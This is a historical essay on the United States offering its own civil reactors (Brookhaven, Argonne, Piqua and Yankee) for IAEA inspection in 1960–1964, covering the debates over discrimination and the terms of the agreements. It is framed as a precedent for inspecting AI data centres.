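# The United States opens its own civil reactors to IAEA inspection in the 1960s, and what a similar offer on AI data centres would involve

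## How international inspection of reactors began, and why the United States offered its own

Nuclear safeguards are the records, reports, design reviews and inspections that an outside body uses to check that a country has not turned civil nuclear material or plants to military use. The main inspecting body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency), which began work in Vienna in 1957. Most countries under its safeguards accept them because a treaty or a supply contract requires it. The United States, which had possessed nuclear weapons since 1945 and pressed harder than most governments for inspection abroad, had no such duty. But from 1962 it let the Agency's inspectors into four of its own civil reactors, and it later widened the arrangement. A government that now wants inspectors in foreign data centres, where companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models,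 can expect to be asked, as Washington was, whether it would accept the same at home.

### Why a civil reactor needs watching

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, whose nucleus splits readily when a neutron hits it. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, whose nucleus mostly does not. Each split releases heat and two or so new neutrons. If one of those neutrons, on average, splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself, and a reactor holds it at that steady level. Some uranium-238 atoms absorb other neutrons and turn within days into plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction.

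The IAEA (1960) explained that ordinary reactor fuel is not weapon material, but normal running turns part of it into plutonium, which a country can extract from the spent fuel and possibly use in a bomb. This extraction, called reprocessing, is done chemically, because plutonium and uranium are different elements. The other route to a bomb is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. At the time, enrichment required an immense gas diffusion plant that only great powers could afford, as France's delegate remarked in the IAEA's *Official Record of the Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1960). The United States had used both routes by August 1945, with highly enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

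A country that buys a reactor in good faith still accumulates bomb material, so for years it may look no different from a country that intends to make weapons. The difference is where the fuel goes. Taking nuclear material from a declared peaceful use to make weapons is called diversion, and inspectors look for it mainly by bookkeeping. They check how much fuel went into the reactor, at what power it ran, and for how long. From these figures a physicist can estimate how much plutonium the spent fuel should hold, and an inspector can check whether the fuel is still there.

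An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded in March 1946 that inspecting nationally run atomic industries would not be an adequate safeguard. It wanted an international authority to own or operate every dangerous plant. That plan failed early in the Cold War. Later arrangements, including the American offer, used the weaker system the committee had rejected, in which governments keep their plants and outsiders inspect them.

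### Atoms for Peace and the bilateral agreements

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations an agency that would collect uranium and other fissile material from the governments that had it and distribute it for peaceful uses. The speech led to a programme of nuclear exports and training called Atoms for Peace. The proposed bank of material never came into being. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, according to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). But the plan for an agency survived, and 81 nations approved its charter, the Statute, in October 1956.

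Critics have long asked why a nuclear power should spread the industry that makes bombs possible. Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked at the Agency for decades, answers that the technology was going to spread anyway. For him the question was whether anyone would attach controls to it, so his argument depends on how well those controls work.

The Statute allowed the Agency to apply safeguards to projects it had assisted, to a deal between two or more countries if the parties asked, and to any of a country's own atomic activities if that country asked. The American offer used the last of these provisions, which no rule obliged any state to use.

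At first the Agency had little to inspect, because most nuclear trade bypassed it. The United States exported reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements. Buyers promised peaceful use and American officials inspected to check, an arrangement called bilateral safeguards. In the IAEA's *Official Record of the Forty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1961), John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, counts about 44 such agreements with about 42 countries, and 23 test or research reactors ready to run abroad with 26 more under construction. A progress report that James Lay circulated to the National Security Council in late 1960 (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*) recorded 62 facilities in 23 countries under American safeguards, with more than 20,000 kilograms of uranium fuel among them.

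The United States wanted to move this work to the Agency. It let its agreements with Chile, Colombia, Lebanon and Pakistan lapse, and renewed six others for only two years, so that those countries would turn to the Agency for help. Part of the reason was competition, since a supplier that insisted on inspection could lose sales to one that did not. The report circulated by Lay mentions rumours that the Soviet Union would offer India a large power reactor with "no strings attached". Canada, which also wrote safeguards into its sales, told the Agency's members in 1960 that it would have to reconsider if other suppliers did not do the same. When British and American officials met that December, the British urged a common Western position on safeguards, according to a record by the Office of the Minister for Science (1960) in London.

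The policy had exceptions from the start. Under Lay's report, bilateral agreements remained the preferred instrument for countries with large joint programmes and wherever politics made them convenient. A committee of Congress soon objected, in the hearing published as *International Atomic Energy Agency*, that the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were discussing a bilateral power agreement with India just after an advisory committee had recommended more support for the Agency.

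### The first rules, January 1961

It made sense to ask buyers to accept the Agency's inspectors only if the inspectors had rules to follow. The Board of Governors, the smaller body of member states that approves safeguards agreements, adopted the first set, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), on 31 January 1961. The document, usually called INFCIRC/26, covered only reactors with a thermal output of less than 100 megawatts, the nuclear material in them, and small research facilities. Thermal output is the heat a reactor gives off, roughly a third of which a power station turns into electricity.

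Under these rules a state submitted the design of its plant to the Agency, which could judge only whether the plant would further a military purpose and whether safeguards would work in it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Against Diversion* (1960), a draft prepared by experts, acknowledged that the military question was hard to settle from a design. The state kept operating logs and accounts of its material for at least two years, following a plan agreed with the Agency. It reported, normally twice a year, how it had used the reactor and where the material was. It had to report any losses beyond the usual amount within 48 hours and give two weeks' notice before a transfer. It also let in inspectors, who examined the plant, audited the books, measured and sampled the material, and tested the measuring instruments. The inspectors could not disclose industrial secrets they came across.

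How often inspectors came depended on arithmetic. The rules limited the error that could build up between two visits, in measuring the material a reactor used or produced, to 0.2 kilograms of plutonium, uranium-233 (a bomb material that reactors can make from thorium) or fully enriched uranium. Less enriched uranium counted for less, by the formula

U = 0.2 / (E/100)²

where E is the enrichment in per cent and U is the number of kilograms equivalent to 0.2 kilograms of the fully enriched kind. At 20 per cent enrichment U is 5 kilograms; at 4 per cent it is 125.

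This led to a table of maximum visits. A reactor that used or could produce up to 1 kilogram a year received no routine inspections, one that used or could produce between 1 and 5 kilograms received one, and each further 5 kilograms added another, up to six a year at 30 kilograms. An allowance of 0.2 kilograms in every 5 amounts to assuming that measurements were accurate to about 4 per cent. That 4 per cent was one standard deviation, which is lenient because a normally distributed error exceeds one standard deviation about one time in three. Under the table, a 2-megawatt research reactor using 90 per cent enriched fuel would be inspected at most once a year, and a 100-megawatt graphite power reactor using natural uranium at most six times.

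The largest gap in the rules was that they had no procedures for reprocessing plants. France's delegate had pointed out that a peaceful industry is easiest to supervise at these plants, where pure plutonium comes out. The rules also did not cover big power stations until the Board extended them to large reactors, in an addendum that the IAEA issued in April 1964. The legal scholar Willrich notes that a broader revised system followed in September 1965. The American government knew the first version was incomplete, and Lay's report calls it only a first step towards a comprehensive system.

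### Vienna, September 1960

The draft of these rules went before the Agency's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, in September 1960. McCone said on the 21st that if the Conference accepted the rules, the United States would ask the Agency to inspect four American reactors for an agreed period. Two were research reactors at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York. The others were the Experimental Boiling Water Reactor at Argonne National Laboratory and a small power plant, cooled and moderated by an organic liquid, then under construction at Piqua, Ohio. He also urged other governments to bring their bilateral deals under the Agency. Eight of America's partners said they were willing to discuss this: Brazil, Denmark, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Thailand and Vietnam. According to Lay's report, they did so "at our request".

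Lay's report, which the government did not write for foreign readers, gives two reasons for offering the reactors. The reactors would be a "field laboratory" for untried procedures, and they would show that international inspection did not infringe national sovereignty without good cause. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Report of the United States Delegation to the Fourth Regular Session* (1961) presents the offer as evidence that the United States was sincere in supporting safeguards. Downing (1968), an official of the same commission, writes in the abstract *International Inspections in the U.S* that the aim was to promote acceptance of the system, and adds that the four reactors were under no other international commitment.

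None of these accounts claims that the inspections would restrain the United States, and they could hardly have done so. By Fischer's figures, the American arsenal had grown from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. The government also had military reactors to make plutonium for more, so it had no reason to divert any from Piqua. Inspections there could usefully show whether the rules worked and how much trouble they caused the plant's operators, which was the part of the burden that doubtful governments said they feared. But those governments also resented that the inspecting powers had weapons and meant to keep them, and the inspections did not change that.

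India drafted an alternative text for the opposition, co-sponsored by Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia. Under it, a country receiving nuclear material would have promised to use it peacefully and, above a certain quantity, submitted accounts. Inspections would have applied only to weapons-grade material, on a schedule the country negotiated, with allowance for its industrial capacity. Supporters of the text argued that the Board's rules would discriminate against poorer countries, however they were worded. In committee, the United States moved not to put the Indian text to a vote, and the motion passed by 35 to 21, with 5 abstentions.

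On 30 September the full Conference passed the rival resolution, sponsored by the United States and 14 other countries, by 43 votes to 19, with 2 abstentions. According to the roll call in the IAEA's *Official Record of the Forty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1960), eight of the 19 opponents were from the Soviet bloc: the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia (which had their own seats), Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. The other eleven were Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon, Cuba, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Iraq, Morocco, the United Arab Republic and Yugoslavia. Ethiopia and Tunisia abstained. Iraq, which had abstained in committee, said it now voted no because the Indian text had never come to a vote.

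The resolution passed by a large majority, but it only "takes note" of the rules and invites the Board to consider the members' views before putting them into effect. The IAEA's *Agency Safeguards* (1960) prints it in full. The Conference never approved the rules itself. The Board approved them four months later, and the American offer could then go forward.

- September 1960: McCone announces the offer of four reactors in Vienna.
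- July 1961: the United States formally proposes to place the four under Agency safeguards.
- 1962: the two sides conclude an agreement, and inspections begin.
- 1964: a further agreement adds the Yankee power station at Rowe, Massachusetts, which at 110 megawatts of electricity was too large for the rules of 1961.
- August and September 1967: a resident team of ten Agency inspectors watches a private plant at West Valley, New York, reprocess fuel from Yankee.
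- December 1967: President Johnson offers to open all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance.
- 1977: the United States and the Agency sign the agreement that carries out Johnson's offer.
- 1980: that agreement enters into force.

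## The complaint of discrimination: three different charges

In Vienna in 1960, opponents of the Agency's rules called them discriminatory. In 1967 West Germany and Italy used the same word about the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the United States and the Soviet Union were drafting. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons would promise never to acquire them and would let the Agency inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities. Japan also opposed the inspection clause. The critics of 1960 and 1967 did not mean quite the same thing by discrimination, so an American offer that satisfied one group might do nothing to satisfy the other.

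The complaint of discrimination covered at least three charges. The status charge was that inspection intrudes on a country's sovereignty, and that only weaker countries have to accept it. The commercial charge was that inspection takes up a firm's time and may expose its trade secrets, which gives uninspected American firms an advantage. The security charge was that the inspected countries give up weapons that the inspecting countries keep. Delegates often combined these charges in a single speech, but they rest on different premises, and inspecting an American power station affects each one differently.

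### Status: who has to let inspectors in

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy programme, made the fullest argument about status. The day after McCone offered the four American reactors for inspection, Bhabha said that India had never opposed safeguards in principle but believed they "must apply equally to all countries", according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1960). He said India already knew how to build reactors that would make plutonium for bombs and did not intend to. Its position therefore did not depend on how the rules would affect India. A week later, in the debate before the final vote, he described the rules as non-discriminatory in form and very discriminatory in practice, according to the IAEA's record.

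The rules could apply to any country, but in practice a country came under them mainly by asking for help. India's Ministry of External Affairs had argued in a note to the American embassy in March 1960 that the controls would reach countries that sought aid, which were necessarily the less industrial ones, and would leave the advanced countries free. Bhabha made a similar argument about equipment, saying that a country that bought a reactor under inspection could copy it and run the copy without inspectors, and that this was easier for countries with more industry.

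Set out in steps, the charge runs:

1. Inspection by outsiders takes from a state some control over its own affairs.
2. A state can accept that loss without humiliation only if all other states accept it too.
3. Under the Agency's rules, only states that need foreign help have to accept it.
4. Most of those states are poor, and many were colonies until recently.

The conclusion is that the rules sort states into ranks, regardless of how well they prevent bombs. The delegate of the United Arab Republic (then Egypt and Syria) relied mostly on the first step of the argument, saying that such elaborate machinery would inevitably encroach on sovereign rights. The Soviet delegate gave the example of neutral Austria, which had started up a research reactor the day before. He said that inspectors would now have to visit it every two months to see whether the Austrians were making bombs from its uranium,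 which he found absurd and humiliating for Austria.

Canada and Britain replied that the burden was light. Michaels, the British delegate, said that scientists at a research reactor would only have to keep records, which they needed anyway, and report from time to time. That is a fair answer to the worry about paperwork, but it misses the second step of the argument, that even a small indignity is an indignity if only some countries suffer it. Michaels's point about the voting was stronger. By his count, only five or six of the 14 countries that opposed the rules in committee were less developed, and most of the less-developed members had voted in favour. The Soviet delegate said the supporters were mainly countries that already had American inspectors under bilateral agreements and hoped the Agency's inspections would be less burdensome. He may well have been right. If so, the Agency's inspectors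 were a step up in status for those countries, and Bhabha was speaking for the ones that had so far avoided inspection altogether.

Six months before McCone spoke, the Indian note had described what would reassure such critics. Former colonies feared that outside control of something as vital as electricity would cost them their independence, the ministry wrote, and they would be reassured only if the great powers submitted to the same system, whether or not they received the Agency's help. McCone's offer was a demonstration of this sort, since inspections at Brookhaven could show that a powerful government can let inspectors in and remain as independent as before.

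The American offer was very small. The Ukrainian delegate remarked that scores of other American reactors would stay outside the system, including some that had nothing to do with peaceful uses. The United States had also volunteered for inspection and chosen the reactors itself, which a country in need of fuel could not do. India did not change its position. At the Agency's General Conference in 1964, according to a press report reprinted in Dawn (2014), Indian delegates acknowledged that the United States and others had opened a number of reactors, but asked for inspection of the rest, including those in the Soviet Union and Britain. Israel joined India in arguing that inspection would endanger its political independence.

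India nevertheless gave way in one important case. Willrich's *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* (1966) records that it had agreed to Agency safeguards on the Tarapur power station, built with American help, once the reactor was running. India had to accept inspectors to get the reactor, as one would expect from the third step of the argument.

### Commerce: who bears the cost

The critics in 1967 were industrial allies of the United States that expected to build and sell nuclear plants themselves. They objected that Article III of the draft treaty, the safeguards clause, bound only the "non-nuclear-weapon states". It placed no inspection obligations on the nuclear-weapon states, meaning those that had exploded a device before 1967.

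The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation later explained the worry in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. The critics expected safeguards to interfere with the efficient running of their plants, and inspectors with access to buildings and records to compromise industrial secrets. This became a charge of discrimination because the treaty would send inspectors into civil plants in Germany, Italy and Japan but not into comparable American ones, and the owners of all these plants would compete for the same customers. A German manufacturer might then lose an order for reasons unrelated to the quality of its reactors.

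An official history of the treaty talks, secret until the U.S. Department of State released it in 2018, records each government's objections. Japan's ambassador in Geneva said Japanese industry disliked the Agency's existing rules and feared that the Soviet draft would let Moscow demand inspection of every facility. He wanted the treaty to say only that inspectors would check the flow of nuclear material, which would give them less reason to look at the machinery. Roberto Gaja of the Italian Foreign Ministry said Italy's constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. West Germany's ambassador to NATO, Wilhelm Grewe, also called the Soviet draft discriminatory.

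These governments had reasons for resisting besides trade secrets. Five of the countries affected belonged to Euratom, the atomic energy body of the European Community, which already ran its own inspections. They wanted the Agency to check Euratom's inspections, not replace them. The sixth member, France, had nuclear weapons and would not sign the treaty. Gaja feared that France might escape Euratom's controls altogether and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. American officials doubted this. If he was right, opening American plants to inspection would not have removed France's advantage.

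The weakest premise in 1967 was that inspection harmed a plant. Few commercial power stations anywhere had been inspected, so the harm was largely a prediction. The Agency's ban on disclosing industrial secrets would do little for a firm whose designs had leaked.

An inspected American reactor could do most to answer this charge. It could test the forecast that inspections would be a burden, since the owners of a working power station can count the days inspectors take up and see whether output falls. Even if the burden proved heavy, American firms would carry it too, so their foreign competitors' disadvantage would shrink. Both effects depend on the choice of plant and on inspectors following the same procedures as they would abroad. Yankee served the purpose much better than a laboratory reactor because it was privately owned and, by Willrich's figures, could produce more than 100 kilograms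 of plutonium a year, which gave inspectors serious work to do.

Canada's position suggests that a government could settle for this. In September 1967 its representative told the NATO allies that, because the Soviet Union would not accept safeguards, Canada would reconsider its objection to their discriminatory character if the United States and Britain publicly undertook to accept them on their own peaceful activities. In February, Johnson (1967) had promised in his *Message to the Delegates to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* that the treaty would be equitable between nuclear and non-nuclear powers and would not hinder the civil industry of the non-nuclear powers. In December he made the offer that Canada had asked of the United States.

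The West German government wanted to go further, and in a note of 21 November it proposed that states refusing safeguards should not share in the rights the treaty conferred. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), advised the Secretary of State that the Soviet Union would clearly reject this and that France would take it as a provocation. American and British offers could equalise burdens between their own firms and German ones, but neither offer could bind a government that refused inspectors.

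Inspection puts one burden on countries without nuclear weapons that the United States does not share, even when its own reactors are inspected. If the records at a Japanese reactor don't balance and some plutonium seems to be missing, the Japanese government has to clear itself of the suspicion that it has broken a treaty. If the same thing happens in Massachusetts, the reactor's owners have an accounting problem and may be embarrassed, but nobody suspects the United States of secretly becoming a nuclear power, since it already has nuclear weapons.

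### Security: who keeps the weapons

On 23 September 1960, according to the IAEA's record, the Soviet delegate in Vienna made the security charge bluntly. He said the proposed system divided the world into inspecting countries and countries subject to inspection. The first group would keep stockpiling and improving atomic weapons, while the second would promise to make none and let the first examine its laboratories. He added that inspectors might pick up discoveries useful for their own countries' weapons.

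It was an odd complaint from a government that was making such weapons itself, and by 1967 the Soviet Union was helping to write a treaty with the same division in it. But the argument does not depend on who makes it, and Bhabha had made it the day before. He said the world's problem was not to cage a puppy so that it would not bite when it grew up, but to cage the tiger of nuclear armament that was already loose.

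The steps are these:

1. A country's safety depends partly on what weapons it has compared with those of countries that might threaten it.
2. A country that accepts the treaty and its inspections gives up the option of nuclear weapons and lets outsiders confirm that it has done so.
3. The nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals, and no inspector visits the plants that supply them.
4. So the treaty fixes an existing inequality in place, and inspection makes it harder to escape.

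India pressed this argument harder after China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. According to *NPT@50*, from IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, India's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks called on the nuclear powers to reduce and eliminate their arsenals and asked for protection for states without nuclear weapons. The delegation saw the American and Soviet drafts as constraining other countries without committing the two powers to anything on their own weapons.

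Inspecting American civil reactors does not answer this charge, because it takes no warhead out of service and gives an unarmed country no protection. Bhabha thought a limited inspection system could even do harm, by creating a false sense of security while covering only programmes far from a bomb.

### What inspectors can learn in a country that already has bombs

The security charge leads to the most damaging objection to the American offer, that inspecting a weapon state's power stations is pointless. The United States lawfully made its bomb material in military plants, so inspectors who found all of Yankee's fuel in place would have learned almost nothing about American weapons.

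The reasoning is easier to follow in terms of odds. How far a clean inspection report should change anyone's mind depends on how likely such a report would be if the country were making bombs, and how likely if it were not:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(clean report, if making bombs) / P(clean report, if not)

If a country's only source of plutonium is one inspected reactor, inspectors might catch a diversion nine times in ten, to use an illustrative figure. The country would then get a clean report one time in ten if it were making bombs and nearly always if it were not, so a clean report would cut the odds of a bomb programme to about a tenth of what they were. The United States would nearly always get a clean report either way, so the report would leave the odds almost unchanged.

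Even if the United States had diverted all the plutonium to weapons, the effect on its arsenal would have been small. A hundred kilograms a year would make some sixteen bombs, at about six kilograms each, as in the Nagasaki weapon. By Fischer's figures, the arsenal grew by an average of almost 2,200 warheads a year between 1952 and 1960.

According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the agreement that eventually carried out Johnson's offer places no limits on how the United States uses its nuclear material, and the government may move material from an inspected plant to one that inspectors cannot enter. In the preamble, the two parties accept that the agreement's purpose must differ from that of agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. The stated purpose is to encourage countries to join the treaty by showing that safeguards would not put them at a commercial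 disadvantage.

The American offer was meant to share the burden of inspection and show that it was bearable, so its failure to detect diversion does not count against it. This defence is more than an excuse made up afterwards, since the American government had given similar reasons in 1960. But it answers only critics who complain about the burden, and does not address the objection to the nuclear arsenals.

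Supporters of this objection tend to overlook that it applies only while the weapon state remains free to make nuclear material for weapons. Civil inspection tells us little about such a state because diverting civil material would break no promise. In September 1960 President Eisenhower proposed that all countries stop producing nuclear material for weapons, under verification. If the United States had committed itself to such a halt, it could have cheated by diverting material from a civil power station, and inspecting the station would have helped verify the halt. Fisher had this connection in mind in November 1967 when he warned that if the Western allies kept the Agency's inspectors out of Euratom's territory, they would prevent further work on the American proposal to stop production.

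### Two test cases

If a nuclear-weapon state opens a single obsolete reactor to inspection, this changes nothing on security and almost nothing on commerce. An obsolete design has few secrets that a competitor would want, and the state's exporting firms continue to work without inspectors. Governments that cared about the commercial issue understood this. When they later discussed which American and British plants the Agency should inspect fully, Australia, backed by Italy, Japan and West Germany, proposed those of advanced design or those sensitive in international competition, which would exclude an obsolete reactor.

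The gesture has some value on the question of status, because a great power has admitted foreign inspectors, though only to a site that it chose and hardly minds opening. The inspectors also gain some practice. McCone's four reactors were not obsolete, but they were small and had little commercial importance, so the 1960 offer was closer to this case than American officials liked to suggest.

Now suppose that the state opens every civil plant but keeps its weapons. If the inspectors use the same procedures as elsewhere, the commercial charge loses most of its force, at least against that state. The status charge also weakens, because the state's large, modern plants are under the same routine as everyone else's. Some of it remains, because the state has volunteered where others are obliged and decides for itself which plants count as civil. Bhabha would not have been satisfied, since he regarded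 a safeguards system as an inherent part of nuclear disarmament and wanted the nuclear powers inside it. The security charge is as strong as it was with the obsolete reactor, because the state has the same number of bombs.

The most complete answer to the commercial charge, inspecting every eligible plant, would also have been expensive. According to the State Department, the United States and Britain would have had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together, and inspecting them all would have doubled the Agency's safeguards budget. About half of the inspections would have taken place in countries where they could detect nothing of importance.

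### The Farley memorandum

Some American officials accepted that the treaty discriminated. On 5 December 1967, three days after Johnson announced his offer, Philip Farley, a Deputy Assistant Secretary of State, proposed giving up on Article III. The allies could not agree on its wording, and Farley thought the delay endangered the treaty and was damaging relations with West Germany and Italy. He suggested a clause that would only recognise safeguards as desirable and call on the signatories to work towards them.

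He considered the existing article desirable but not essential. He thought it gave only "marginal additional assurance", since inspectors would visit declared plants and would not find secret ones, and a country that wanted a bomb could always withdraw from the treaty. The history also paraphrases him as saying that the article added a discriminatory element. He found it incongruous that the United States and the Soviet Union should delay the treaty over a provision that neither needed for its own security, and thought the states whose interests were at stake should negotiate safeguards themselves, through the IAEA.

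Farley's doubts about secret plants mean that the argument from odds also applies to countries without weapons. If such a country has a hidden source of plutonium, a clean report from its declared reactor is no more informative than one from Yankee. His memorandum also shows that at least one senior official who wanted the treaty to succeed thought Johnson's offer had not removed the discrimination. Three days later Henry Owen, chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Council, recommended the same fallback if the parties could not agree by the middle of January.

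ACDA rejected the proposal on 14 December. It warned that others would see a retreat as a defeat for the United States, and pointed out that the President had just made a public offer. The history does not record ACDA denying that the article discriminated. ACDA argued instead that Farley had overlooked the benefit of inspection to non-nuclear countries, which needed safeguards to be sure that their rivals were keeping their promises. It gave the example of Egypt, which would suspect Israel for as long as Israel's facilities went uninspected, and said such suspicions were among the main reasons countries wanted bombs. ACDA also thought that inspection in Eastern Europe would in time put pressure on the Soviet Union to accept it too.

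It added that the allies' difficulties came less from Article III than from Articles I and II, which contained the promises about weapons, and from the indefinite duration of those promises. If that was correct, much of what the allies said about inspectors and trade secrets was really the security charge, and opening American reactors to inspection would not have settled it, however many were opened.

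The argument about rivals is the best answer to the security charge, because it treats inspection as a way for unarmed countries to reassure one another. Its strength depends on who the rival is. Egypt could hope for inspectors in Israel, if Israel signed. India's rival was China, which had tested a bomb before 1967, so the treaty would not have required China to admit inspectors even if it had joined.

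## What the agreements of 1962 and 1964 bound the United States to

India's delegates judged the American offer mainly by how many reactors it covered. Its terms mattered too, because a government can open a reactor to inspection while committing itself to very little. The United States signed two agreements with the Agency, one in 1962 for four small reactors and one in 1964 that added the Yankee power station. Most of their clauses copy or cite the rules of January 1961. The ones that differ mostly deal with problems that arise only when the inspected country has nuclear weapons or has asked for inspection without needing anything in return.

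### Four reactors, 1962

The Board accepted the American invitation on 28 February 1962. Harlan Cleveland, an Assistant Secretary of State, and Sigvard Eklund, the Agency's Director General, signed the agreement in Washington on 30 March, and it took effect on 1 June. According to the preamble, printed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1962), the United States wanted to support the safeguards programme and help develop it by providing a "field laboratory". Lay's private report had used the same phrase two years earlier. The preamble also states that the Agency had given the reactors no assistance, which affected what the Agency could do if the United States broke the agreement.

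The agreement set a limit for each reactor on how often inspectors could come and how often the United States had to report:

- The Brookhaven Graphite Research Reactor, of 20 thermal megawatts, burned uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Inspectors could come at any time, and reports were monthly.
- The Brookhaven Medical Research Reactor, of 3 megawatts, burned the same fuel. It had at most two inspections and two reports a year.
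- The Experimental Boiling Water Reactor at Argonne, of 40 megawatts, burned mostly slightly enriched uranium. It had at most four inspections and four reports a year.
- The Piqua reactor, of 45.5 megawatts, also burned slightly enriched uranium. It had at most two inspections and two reports a year.

The Atomic Energy Commission owned all four reactors. A company set up by universities ran the two at Brookhaven, Argonne's staff ran the third, and the city of Piqua ran the fourth. Inspectors had open access to the graphite reactor, although the table in the 1961 rules stopped at six visits a year. Open access suited a reactor where inspectors were meant to try out their methods.

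The United States promised not to use the four reactors "in such a way as to further any military purpose" during the term of the agreement. The promise also covered any special fissionable material (plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium) that the reactors produced in that time. The wording comes from the Agency's Statute, which requires the same promise from countries that receive the Agency's help. The United States made the promise for a short term, two years for the Brookhaven and Piqua reactors and one year for Argonne's, which the parties could extend only by mutual agreement.

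The United States got easier terms on design review than the rules provided. Normally a state submitted its plans and waited for a decision, but the Agency approved all four designs in the agreement itself. It also gave up the right to object to later changes, unless they ruled out peaceful use or effective inspection.

### Boundaries and research

Brookhaven and Argonne were large government laboratories, and the agreement opened only small parts of them. An annex defines the area included at each reactor. For the graphite reactor it lists six numbered structures, including the fan house, the stack and the canal where spent fuel lay under water, but not the laboratory building next door, number 703. For the medical reactor it includes only the block of the Medical Research Center where the reactor stood. At Piqua the boundary is a surveyed line between iron spikes that encloses 3.341 acres.

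These lines had legal force. The Agency's general rules for inspectors included a paragraph on the places they could enter, and for this agreement the parties limited that paragraph to the four facilities. An inspector therefore had no right to enter building 703 to see what scientists were doing with a sample there.

Another clause dealt with research. Laboratories like Brookhaven take money from many sponsors, some of which might be military. The two sides agreed that a reactor's use would count as peaceful, whoever sponsored or conducted the work, if the work fell within a recognised area of basic research or aimed at a specified peaceful application. The results also had to be published openly or, on request, given to the Agency for possible publication. The Navy, for example, could have paid for a basic study of how neutrons damage steel without breaking the promise.

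The clause was practical because an inspector can check whether a paper has been published much more easily than he can judge a sponsor's motives. Its weakness is that published basic research can also be useful to weapon designers. The 1964 agreement loosened the wording. Its publication condition appears to apply only to work on a peaceful application, so basic research would qualify without being published. That agreement also limited how far inspectors could go in verifying that research was peaceful. They could enter the facility, question the people doing the work there and read the documents on hand, but they had no right to see papers that the sponsor kept elsewhere.

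### Exchanging one batch of material for another

The hardest problem was spent fuel. To recover the plutonium, the United States had to send the fuel to a reprocessing plant, and American reprocessing plants also served the weapons programme. Representative Craig Hosmer raised this in August 1962 at a hearing published as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962). He asked about fuel returned from foreign reactors under the Agency's safeguards, and how the government could keep inspectors from following it into plants that were not separate from the military ones.

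Henry Smyth, the American representative to the Agency, called this a real but temporary difficulty. He expected companies to build plants solely for peaceful work, in the United States or elsewhere, and thought the government might accept inspectors in an American plant of that kind. The government did so at West Valley in 1967.

In the meantime the agreement relied on substitution. Suppose the United States wanted to send spent fuel containing 10 kilograms of plutonium to a closed plant. Under the 1962 agreement it would:

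1. arrange the transfer with the Agency's approval;
2. put at least 10 kilograms from its uninspected stocks under safeguards, less an allowance for normal processing losses;
3. send the fuel, after which the Agency would suspend safeguards on it for as long as the substitute stayed under inspection.

The logic is that of a bank, which owes a depositor a sum of money and not particular banknotes. If the uninspected stock is M, the plutonium in the fuel is Y and the substitute is S, then after the exchange the uninspected stock is

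M + Y − S

and because S is at least equal to Y, apart from the allowance for losses, this is no larger than M. Inspectors lose sight of the original plutonium, but the United States gains none for weapons. There was an exception for small amounts. As long as the total sent out never exceeded 1 kilogram of plutonium at any one time, the United States did not have to substitute anything.

Without such an exchange, plutonium could not leave the four reactors unless the two sides agreed to apply safeguards at another plant. The 1964 agreement kept the exchange but relaxed two conditions. In 1962 the substitute had to be under safeguards before the fuel moved, but the 1964 agreement allowed this to happen "at a time to be agreed". The Agency also promised to give any approval needed to suspend safeguards inside the United States, which made its consent a formality.

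### Yankee joins, 1964

In February 1964 the Board extended its rules to reactors of 100 thermal megawatts or more. Eklund and Smyth signed the second agreement in Vienna on 15 June, and it came into force on 1 August. It covered Yankee, the two Brookhaven reactors and Piqua, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1964). Argonne's reactor, whose one-year term was due to end in mid-1963, is no longer listed there, without a stated reason. Yankee's thermal output of 600 megawatts was about nine-tenths of the total for the four reactors.

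Yankee was also the first of these reactors to be privately owned. About a dozen New England utilities owned it through the Yankee Atomic Electric Company, according to TIME. The company did not sign the agreement. In 1962 the United States had promised that it would not itself use the reactors for a military purpose. In 1964 it promised that the reactors "will not be used" for such a purpose, which made the government responsible for the conduct of a private company.

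The new rules gave inspectors much more access to Yankee than they had at Piqua. The IAEA's extended rules applied the old rate, one visit for each 5 kilograms of material a year, to larger quantities. If this gave more than twelve visits a year, as it did above about 60 kilograms, inspectors could come at any time. Willrich puts Yankee's plutonium at more than 100 kilograms a year, which would have meant some 20 visits, so the station was open to inspectors at all times. The Agency could keep inspectors in the United States for this purpose and send them without notice.

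Under one strict term, if the two sides disagreed about how much plutonium a reactor had made, the Agency's calculation stood until they settled the matter. This was a serious concession, because the United States had been making plutonium for twenty years and could reasonably claim to know more about it than the Agency did.

The 1964 agreement omitted a safeguard that the Board had just added to its rules. Plutonium from one reactor can fuel another, which makes more plutonium. The 1961 rules covered only the first generation, and the 1964 extension covered all later generations from large reactors. But the American agreement's list of applicable procedures includes only the extension's section on reports and inspections. The American promise also covers only material that the four reactors themselves produced. If another American reactor had burned Yankee's plutonium, the promise would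 not have covered the plutonium that reactor made.

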